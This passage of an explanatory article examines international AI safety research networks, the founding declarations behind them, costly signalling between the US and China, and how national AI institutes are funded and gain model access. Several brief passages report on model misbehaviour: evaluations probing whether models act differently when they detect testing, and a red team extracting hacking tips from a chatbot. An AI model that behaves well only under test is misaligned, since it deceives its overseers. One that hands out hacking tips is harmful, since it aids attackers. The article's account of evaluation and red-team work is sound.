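# International networks for AI safety research and their credibility with rival states

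## What these networks are and what makes a rival believe them

International networks for AI safety research are standing arrangements through which governments and scientists from several countries jointly study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most date from 2023 or later. Their members test AI models, compare methods, write reports on the evidence and meet regularly. The networks have little or no power to give orders to governments or companies, so their effect depends on whether those who do have that power believe what they publish. Allies believe them fairly readily, but a rival state, meaning one that competes with a network's leading members for power or technology, is much harder to convince. The rivals that matter most in this field are the United States and China.

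AI safety researchers try to find, measure and reduce the harm that advanced AI systems can do. Much of their work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether a model will break into a company's computers, help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or act differently when it detects that it is being tested. Other researchers work on remedies, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring them for cases where that training fails.

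Most of the concern is about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. Findings about them go out of date quickly because the frontier moves. A United Nations scientific panel estimated in July 2026 that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel also described a timing problem, in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

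### Why one state's findings matter to another

Harm from AI crosses borders. People in one country can use a model from another to attack computers in a third, and a government that has never trained a frontier model still has to deal with the consequences. The UN panel found that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. Most governments therefore depend on what American and Chinese developers do, and the United States and China also depend on what each other's developers do.

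Neither the United States nor China will slow AI development on the other's word. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with President Xi on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that staying ahead was American laboratories' best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.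 Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported an offer from either side to slow down first.

Between rivals, a warning from one side is suspect whatever its merits. If the leader in the race calls a technology dangerous, the follower may think the leader is trying to hold it back. If the leader calls the follower's models dangerous, the warning looks like trade policy. A finding that both sides helped produce, or that both can check, attracts less suspicion.

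### The main bodies

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models, researches their risks and writes guidance. Ten such institutes and offices form a network, formally called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, written for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guide.

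Two other bodies write shared assessments, reports in which experts from many countries sum up the evidence on AI and its risks. States at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the first, the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), its experts had full discretion over the content. However, the British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat is inside the British institute, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). China has a seat on the report's advisory panel. The United States backed the previous edition but not the 2026 one, although the 2026 list of contributors still includes scientists at American universities, among them Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

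The UN scientific panel is the second assessment body. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Agreement between the report and the panel is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had nobody in common.

China leads the newest organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among its founding members. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity, rather than as an exclusive club. At a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, policy specialists noted that no Western state and few African states had joined, and they saw more "optics" than clear commitments.

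The United States and China talk directly through unofficial dialogues and a newer government channel. The unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, are regular talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington calls the government channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments' announcements, both in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely.

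| Body | Founded | Who takes part | What it produces | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Joint tests; guidance on evaluation | US in, China out |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 (mandate) | Over 100 experts; advisers from 29 nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies | Shared assessment | China in, US out of the 2026 edition |
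| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Yearly assessment and shorter briefs, without policy advice | Experts sit as individuals; both states belong to the UN dialogue that discusses the findings |
| WAICO | July 2026 | 29 founding states | Cooperation on AI and its governance | China in, US out |
| Unofficial dialogues | October 2023 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety; others earlier | Scientists and policy experts | Private talks; joint statements | People from both, neither government |
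| US-China government channel | September 2026 | The two governments | Talks on risks and benefits; a line for reporting incidents | Both in |

As the last column shows, the bilateral channel is the only body that includes both governments at the end of 2026. It exists for talks and warnings and has no research programme of its own. Every other body has to persuade at least one of the two governments from outside.

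### Three tests of scientific advice

Environmental policy researchers have long asked why governments use some expert advice and ignore the rest. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management in the United States, international farm research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that advice has to be salient, credible and legitimate at once. The group's better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the same case.

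Credibility is how far an audience believes that findings are accurate and honestly reached. Legitimacy is how far the audience accepts that the body behind the findings was fairly composed and heard the audience's side. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time. For example, a farmer deciding when to plant needs to know both when the rains will come and how much will fall.

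A finding can be credible without being legitimate or useful. In an invented case, three allied institutes test a model from a rival state and find that it takes control of a simulated water plant in 40 of 100 attempts. They publish the method, and the finding is credible because the rival's own engineers repeat the test and get 41. But it lacks legitimacy because the institutes tested no models from their own countries and gave nobody from the rival state a say in the choice of test, so the rival's officials dismiss the exercise as a campaign against their industry. If the institutes had invited the rival's experts from the start and tested models from every side, but taken so long that the developer had already withdrawn the model, the result would be credible and legitimate but of little use to anyone deciding whether to allow that model's release.

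Cash and colleagues argue that each test has a threshold, and that a high score on two does not make up for missing the threshold on the third. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored because it did not address the questions before them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had a different problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that it lacked scientists and perspectives from their countries.

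All three qualities depend on the audience. Few ministers can check a technical result, so they judge it by who took part, which organisation ran the work, and whether interests seem to have steered it. An American official and a Chinese one may read the same list of authors and draw opposite conclusions. Relevance varies just as much. In the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. A careful study of frontier risks may be sound and fair but still not address the decision facing a government with few AI engineers and little computing power.

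The tests can also conflict. Involving officials in a study makes researchers more likely to ask useful questions, but it can make the answers look political. The UN panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because, they said, recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. That protected the panel's credibility but made its work somewhat less relevant, which is probably the right choice for a body that both Washington and Beijing are meant to read.

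### Believing the findings and believing the promises

People often confuse whether a rival believes a network's findings with whether it believes that the members will keep their promises. A finding describes what happened in a test, which someone else can repeat with enough access, but no experiment can settle in advance whether the members will keep a promise.

Success on the first question can make the second harder. If Chinese officials accept an American test showing that a new model can break into power grids, they may conclude that the United States now has a weapon and trust its assurances less. The Shenzhen meeting centered on promises of this second kind. Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. No evaluation of a model could show whether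 either army will comply.

International relations scholars have a standard account of when promises deserve belief. "Cheap talk" is a statement that a liar can make as readily as an honest state, because the speaker loses nothing by making it. A costly signal is a statement or action that involves some loss for the sender, and it is informative when a bluffing state would refuse to accept that loss. Kai Quek's 2021 article *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when others know they have a reason to bluff.

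The condition fits on one line. Let *c* be the cost of the signal, *S* what a sincere state gains if its rival believes it, and *B* what a bluffer gains from the same belief. The signal tells them apart when

*S* > *c* > *B*.

If *S* is 10 and *B* is 4, only the sincere state will give up 6 to send a signal, so the rival can believe it. Both states would give up 3, so the rival learns nothing from a signal that requires only that much.

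The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of cost in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state sinks costs when it spends money up front, and ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise in front of its own voters. Quek's scheme adds two more: installment costs, which a state keeps paying whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it pays at once but can recover through later conduct. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in 2023. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips (installment costs) and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs).

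Some expensive acts are poor signals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals here, because it buys time to reach a position of dominance. *B* is then larger than *S*, so no value of *c* can be both above *B* and below *S*. Sunk and installment costs therefore don't work, because they fall on honest and dishonest states alike, and the dishonest state is willing to bear them. A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle, but it has to exceed what the state would gain by breaking it. That gain may grow enormously as the technology improves, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or leave office. Patell and Guest find reducible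 costs more promising, such as assets that a state hands over and gets back only if it keeps its word, though they concede that such schemes have little precedent.

Their case is extreme. Members of a research network mostly make smaller promises, such as to publish results, share a method or warn others of an accident. They have less to gain by breaking these, so an ordinary concern for reputation may be enough to deter them. Patell and Guest also point out that a rival needs only enough confidence to refrain from drastic action, not certainty. A new testing laboratory is a weak signal of restraint, because a state that wanted to know what its own models can do would build one anyway.

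A stronger signal would be for an institute to publish a bad result about its own country's leading model while that model is still on sale. The company would lose business and the government would be embarrassed. A state that talked about safety only to hobble its competitors would have little reason to accept that. Such a result would also help on the first question, since people tend to believe evidence that hurts whoever presents it. Security limits this openness. The Canadian institute, in a piece that AISI summarised, argues for as much transparency as possible about evaluations, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards.

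Statements that require no sacrifice from a state can still be useful. CSET notes that the United States benefited from a direct line to Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and Patell and Guest observe that regular diplomacy lets states negotiate commitments that do require sacrifice and find out whether the other side believes them. A network's founding declaration is mostly a statement of this kind and usually has no legal force. A rival has reason to take it seriously once members act on it in ways they would rather have avoided.

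## Writing the founding declaration and reading what it commits states to

A rival state has to work out what members committed to in a founding declaration before it can judge whether they have acted on it. This takes some care because diplomats want many governments to sign, and they often reach agreement by choosing words that each government can read in its own way. A page of text may contain one or two commitments and a dozen expressions of goodwill.

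### Taking a text apart

A reader can separate the undertakings from the rest by putting the same seven questions to every clause.

| Question | A loose answer | A tight answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "We", all signatories together | A named ministry or institute in each country |
| How strong is the verb? | "Recognise", "intend", "endeavour" | "Will" in a political text, "shall" in a treaty |
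| What must they deliver? | "Common understanding" | A test report, a dataset, a guide |
| By when? | No date | A fixed day, or the same day every year |
| Who checks? | Nobody | A secretariat, an outside reviewer, or anyone who reads the published reports |
| Who pays? | No mention of money | A stated share for each member |
| How does a state leave? | It stops turning up | Written notice and a waiting period |

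A declaration's verbs need the most attention. A government that "recognises" or "affirms" something is stating an opinion, and it need only keep that opinion to keep its word. "Intend" and "plan" describe a government's intentions when it signs, so it can later drop the plan without breaking a commitment. "Will" is a promise about conduct, and "shall", in a treaty, creates a legal duty. But even a strong verb commits a state to little if the duty itself is vague. Almost any behaviour would satisfy a treaty duty that a state "shall endeavour to promote dialogue".

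Qualifiers weaken the verb further. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" let each signatory decide whether action is called for. "May include" makes every task on a list optional. Drafters sometimes have good reasons for such words, such as security, but when a signatory doesn't act, outsiders cannot tell whether the exception is justified or the signatory has broken its promise.

A clause is a commitment if a friendly reader and a hostile one, looking back after a year, would have to agree on whether a member had done what it signed up to. If they could honestly disagree, the clause is closer to a statement of attitude.

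### The Seoul Statement of Intent

The network of institutes grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, a text of fewer than 500 words that leaders issued at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the network's founding document. The text published by the UK government lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

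The declaration assigns its commitments to "we", meaning all eleven signatories together. It gives no ministry or institute a task of its own, so if nothing happens, no particular body has failed to do its part.

In the opening paragraphs, the leaders affirm that coordination is important, commend the work of creating institutes, and acknowledge the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". These opinions don't require anyone to do anything, but they give outsiders a standard to quote. If the network published a test that nobody else could repeat, a rival could point out that its founders had acknowledged the need for reproducible evidence.

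The commitments come later in the declaration and are weak. The signatories "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding, partly "by endeavouring to promote" compatible methods. A government would meet this commitment if it took one small step in that direction, or if it sincerely intended to but then ran out of money.

The most concrete passage lists possible steps: sharing information about models' abilities, limits and risks; monitoring harms and safety incidents; exchanging evaluations or building them together; setting up shared technical resources; and research security, meaning measures to stop shared research from giving a rival secrets or an advantage. But the steps only "may include" these things, and the two items a rival would most want to see, information about models and joint evaluations, are also qualified by "as appropriate"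 or "where appropriate".

The leaders intend to coordinate their efforts to, among other things, "report progress". This is the closest they come to a check on performance, but they do not specify who will receive the reports, when, or what the reports should contain. They end with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network "among key partners", whom they do not name.

Signing the declaration did not guarantee a place in the network, and a state could join without having signed. Germany and Italy had signed, which made them potential members, but CSIS recounts that in September 2024 the American secretaries of commerce and state announced that the last place at that stage would go to Kenya, which had not signed.

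### The mission statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after Seoul, with a short mission statement. National leaders had made the commitments at Seoul, but here the heads of institutes and government offices made them. These officials had the staff to start work at once, "in line with our respective mandates", but could not commit their governments to laws or future budgets. A rival state therefore has to ask how much standing each office has within its own government.

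The members named four areas of work and used the verb "plan" in all of them:

- **Research.** They plan to study the risks and abilities of advanced AI systems and share the most relevant results, "as appropriate".
- **Testing.** They plan to work towards common good practice. This may include joint tests and sharing the results of national evaluations, "as appropriate".
- **Guidance.** They plan to help develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests, "where appropriate".
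- **Inclusion.** They plan to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, "where appropriate".

An outsider could easily check whether a joint test had taken place, but the declaration makes joint tests optional. The members ran one anyway, and Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, reported that the results of this first test were released at the launch.

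The funding was also separate from the mission statement. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards institute, lists more than $11 million alongside the statement, and Jackson reported that the money was for research into AI-generated content. The mission statement has no budget, so it does not oblige members to provide more when that money runs out.

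Neither the Seoul Statement nor the mission statement sets a deadline or a voting rule, or creates a secretariat. Without a secretariat, members have to lend staff, and those that lend the most are likely to shape the work. Because there is no voting rule, the members must all agree or some must go ahead without the others. The arrangement is also easy to change. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name without needing any parliament's approval.

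### The Bletchley Declaration

The Seoul signatories were building on a declaration that a much larger group, 28 countries and the European Union, had endorsed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The countries were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

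In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatory states "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". "Resolve" is a firmer verb than the leaders in Seoul used, but "support" could mean anything from funding a laboratory to sending a delegate. The only date in the declaration is 2024, when the states hope to meet again.

China had endorsed an "internationally inclusive" network, and a year later a group that included the United States and Britain launched one without China. A Chinese official might well see that as a broken promise but could not show a breach, because the network endorsed at Bletchley was to include "existing and new" cooperation of every kind, even agreements between two or a few countries. This broad wording made it easy for both the United States and China to sign, but it also left each free to work without the other.

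The promise of a shared scientific report came from the same summit, but it was made in a separate statement by the British chair, not in the declaration. The statement named Yoshua Bengio as the report's leader, defined what would be produced and set the next summit as the deadline. Bengio's team published an interim version days before the leaders met in Seoul. The research network had no leader, product or deadline, and the group that followed a year later was narrower. This contrast is consistent with the idea that states are more likely to deliver on precisely worded commitments, but two cases prove little, particularly since a report is easier to produce than a network.

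### How a treaty differs from a political statement

All three texts are political statements rather than treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. Parties must carry out a treaty in good faith and cannot use their own domestic law to excuse a breach. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation, and after a serious breach the other parties may suspend or end it. A change of government does not cancel these duties.

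A political statement has none of these effects. In a paper that the Council of Europe hosts, the American lawyer Duncan Hollis writes that with political commitments "law provides none of the normative force". A government that ignores one may lose trust or face retaliation, but it has not broken the law.

Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal duties, which others have to infer mostly from the wording. Treaty drafters write "shall", "agree" and "enter into force". Drafters who want to avoid legal duties write "will" or "intend" and leave out any procedure for ratification, the formal step by which a state accepts a treaty after signing it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister insisted that he had never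 meant to conclude one. The boundary between binding and non-binding agreements is unclear enough that the United Nations International Law Commission has a special rapporteur studying it. A title such as "Statement of Intent" removes most of the doubt about whether a declaration is binding.

### The WAICO agreement

The agreement that set up the World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July 2026, but signing alone did not make the agreement binding. The law professor Magliveras (2026) explains that it enters into force only once three states have ratified it.

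By late November 2026, two states had taken that decision at home. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, so one more state would complete the required three.

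Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 9 November. Most of them had yet to ratify and so had no duties as members. A ministry spokesman presented China's early ratification as proof of its sincerity and firm commitment. The ratification shows that Beijing wants the organisation to exist, but it is a weak signal of restraint. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and expects to gain influence through it, so it would have ratified just as quickly if it cared only about influence.

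The same seven questions give a mixed result. On the running of the organisation, the answers are tight:

- **Decisions.** A council decides by consensus, or by two-thirds of the members present and voting if every effort at consensus fails. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would then be enough if nobody abstained. With only three members, two would have to attend, and both would have to vote in favour. Magliveras gives 13 votes and one vote, but both figures fall short of two-thirds.
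- **Money.** Members owe yearly contributions on a scale based on the one that the Universal Postal Union uses. The organisation may also take money from companies, individuals and others if the council approves and the money does not distort its aims.
- **Leaving.** A member must give at least one year's written notice and still owes whatever it has not paid.

The agreement's commitments on AI itself are as loose as those made in Seoul. Members are to address AI risks together, promote safe and trustworthy AI, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source work. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its purposes and functions, as Magliveras sets them out, include no duty to test a model, report an accident or publish a finding, so a member that paid its dues could comply in full without ever evaluating a system.

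Magliveras thinks the organisation could later adopt legally binding principles on AI without a new treaty, at a time when none of the UN's work on AI is heading towards binding law. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards. SESEC also notes that the council may admit non-member states as observers, so a sceptical government could watch the organisation at work without taking on any duties.

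### Why governments choose loose wording

Speed is the most obvious reason. The network's members held their first meeting six months after the Seoul Statement. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, has moved far more slowly. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the European Union signed on the first day and took twenty months to ratify. The database shows no ratification by Iceland or Israel, which signed the same day, or by Canada or Japan, which signed in February 2025. Frontier models change several times in twenty months, and so do the tests they require.

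Ratification is a particular obstacle in the United States, where a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president who wants to join a research network this year will nearly always prefer a statement. Loose wording also attracts more signatories. The United States and China probably would not both have endorsed the Bletchley Declaration if it had required them to show each other test results. Researchers are also still learning how to test AI systems, which is a good reason not to fix a method in law.

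Nobody can show a breach of commitments worded this loosely, so a rival can learn very little from a signature. In the Seoul Statement, for example, the United States and the other signatories affirmed that they intended to use and spread a shared understanding of the science, drawn from assessments "such as" the International AI Safety Report. The United States then declined to back the report's 2026 edition. No critic could prove that it had broken its word, because an intention can lapse and "such as" left it free to prefer another assessment. A Chinese official would learn from this that American support for the network's texts can end with a change of administration, and that the texts provide no way to object.

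A little arithmetic shows why. Let *G* be what a state gains by going back on its word, *L* what it loses if others can prove that it did, and *p* the chance that they can prove it. The promise restrains the state only if

*pL* > *G*.

Suppose that *G* is 3 and *L* is 10. A vague clause might give critics a one-in-ten chance of proving a breach, so the expected loss is 1 and the state gains by breaking its commitment. A clause with a date and a visible product might raise the chance to nine in ten, which makes the expected loss 9, more than the gain. If the drafters instead put the vague clause in a treaty, and this doubles *L* to 20, the expected loss is 2, which is still less than the gain. The WAICO agreement is a weak signal about safety because, although its legal force raises the penalty for a breach, its members have promised almost nothing on AI risk that they could breach.

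### Drafting a stronger signal

Drafters can strengthen a political text without turning it into a treaty by making its commitments more precise. The resolution that created the UN scientific panel is not a treaty, but it specifies the number of experts and calls for a yearly report. At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised in a separate text to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in France, so anyone could check when that summit opened which companies had published one.

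Drafters first choose whether to name a product. Before the network's launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged members in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to seek consensus on some safety practices, and suggested companies' safety frameworks in particular. The mission statement could have committed members to a common guide to such frameworks, with a date for the first edition. Members instead planned to "facilitate shared approaches", and in 2026 they finished their first guide to good practice, which was on a different subject.

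Dates and public reporting turn a product into something that a rival can check. The mission statement's plan to share test results "as appropriate" might become:

> By 31 March each year, each member institute will publish a list of the joint tests it took part in, the models it tested and the results. If it withholds a result, it will say so and give the reason.

This wording creates no legal duty, but it makes each institute responsible for its own report, and a missing report will be visible on 1 April. Institutes may still keep details secret, but others will see that they have done so. A rival state can then draw its own conclusions if many results are withheld and all of them concern one country's models.

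Some governments would refuse to sign such a clause. A refusal can be informative, but a government may also have honest reasons, such as laws that protect companies' secrets. To keep many signatories, drafters can put the precise promises in an annex that only willing governments sign. Leaders did something similar in Seoul, where the Statement of Intent was an annex to a broader declaration.

Precision also has limits. A promise to hold a workshop by a set date takes almost no effort to keep, so it is much weaker evidence of commitment than a promise to publish test results for a member's own leading models. A deadline can also do harm if a team that needs another three months publishes weak work to meet it.

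Rivals have agreed to a text of this kind before. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act on security, cooperation and human rights in Europe. They stated that the act was not a treaty, but agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review how each state had carried it out. Western delegates used that meeting to criticize the Soviet Union's treatment of dissidents. The Soviet government disliked the criticism, but it had agreed to the review, and its delegation stayed through the meeting.

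## Setting up national institutes that can do the research

To carry out a declaration it has signed, a government needs engineers who can test a frontier model, computers to run the tests on, and a developer willing to hand the model over. Most governments have given this work to an AI safety institute. The institute's host, budget and partners affect its credibility abroad.

### Choosing a host

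Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that none of the three has any power to regulate. Other governments adopted the idea but chose different host organisations. The funding figures below come from the same study.

| Institute | Host | Funding in 2024 |
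|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science ministry | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| Japan | A government agency for information technology | Unclear |
| European Union | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
| Canada | Industry ministry | C$50 million |
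| France | A state measurement laboratory and a computer science institute | Unclear |

An institute inside a standards agency benefits from the agency's reputation for neutral measurement, which makes foreign readers more likely to trust its findings. An institute inside a ministry has more direct access to political leaders. For example, Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. University researchers can usually publish and work with foreigners more freely, but few hold security clearances, and companies have less reason to trust them with unreleased models.

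### Legal protection

Most governments set up their institutes without passing a law, which was quick but left ministers free to change the aims or the leadership. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to establish the American institute in law before the end of the year, as CSIS recounts. Congress had not done so by June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

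Meanwhile, the administration hired a director for the institute in April and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST would fill in, and he was still doing both jobs in November.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives its institute a legal basis. But a statute guarantees only that an institute exists, and a legislature can still underfund it. Political support can also give an institute much of the same security, for as long as that support lasts. Rishi Sunak created the British institute without an act of parliament, and it kept its funding under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham.

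### Money and staff

In 2024 a typical institute had around $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff, though the American one had only about a dozen. Britain's was already the exception, with a budget of about £50 million a year.

The gap has since widened. Britain's AI Security Institute now reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The American centre still gets $10 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that at about an eighth of the British budget, although the United States has most of the leading developers. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would raise the institute's annual budget by about 45%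 if spread over four years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

An institute's budget can affect its findings. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An institute with $10 million that employed 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each would have nothing left for computing. It might publish honest results that understate the risk, and a rival that spent more on the same test would find a greater risk and suspect the institute of hiding something.

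Salaries are another difficulty. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior leaders at the British institute can earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Few governments can count on finding people willing to do that. A small institute will probably do better to specialise, for example in tests in its country's languages, than to copy the British one on a smaller budget.

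### Getting access to unreleased models

To find dangers before the public is exposed to them, an institute needs access to a model before its release. Nearly all institutes depend on the developer's consent for this access. The British institute has no regulatory power, but in return for access, its "red team", a group that simulates attacks, tells developers about the weaknesses it finds. The developers try to fix them and report back. The team recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

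The American centre works through written agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and later renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what the model itself was able to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

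The weakness of relying on consent is that a company that dislikes an institute's conclusions can stop cooperating, which gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms. Companies also decide how much to share. The New York Times reports that British researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained, but their institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Perhaps companies describe their general methods but withhold the details. The details matter because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and testers who know how a company trained it are better placed to find that out.

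The European Union chose to compel developers to cooperate. Under its AI Act, the Commission, which houses the AI Office, can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these powers to start in August 2026, so there is little experience of how well they work. A company can also avoid them by keeping a model off the European market.

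### How Britain and the United States changed their institutes' aims

Both of the original institutes dropped the word "safety" in 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference in February. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) attributes the change to a focus on serious risks with security implications. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a criminal misuse team with the interior ministry.

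Most of the institute's frontier research from 2024 survived. The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how people could control systems that don't, and how chatbots influence opinions.

The United States went further in June 2025, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists the new tasks, which include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing American dominance of international AI standards. An industry association welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing, but CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and departures at NIST had raised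 doubts about its capacity.

CAISI's role became less certain on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they only consult NIST. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would feed into CAISI's testing or run alongside it.

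Secrecy grew over the following months:

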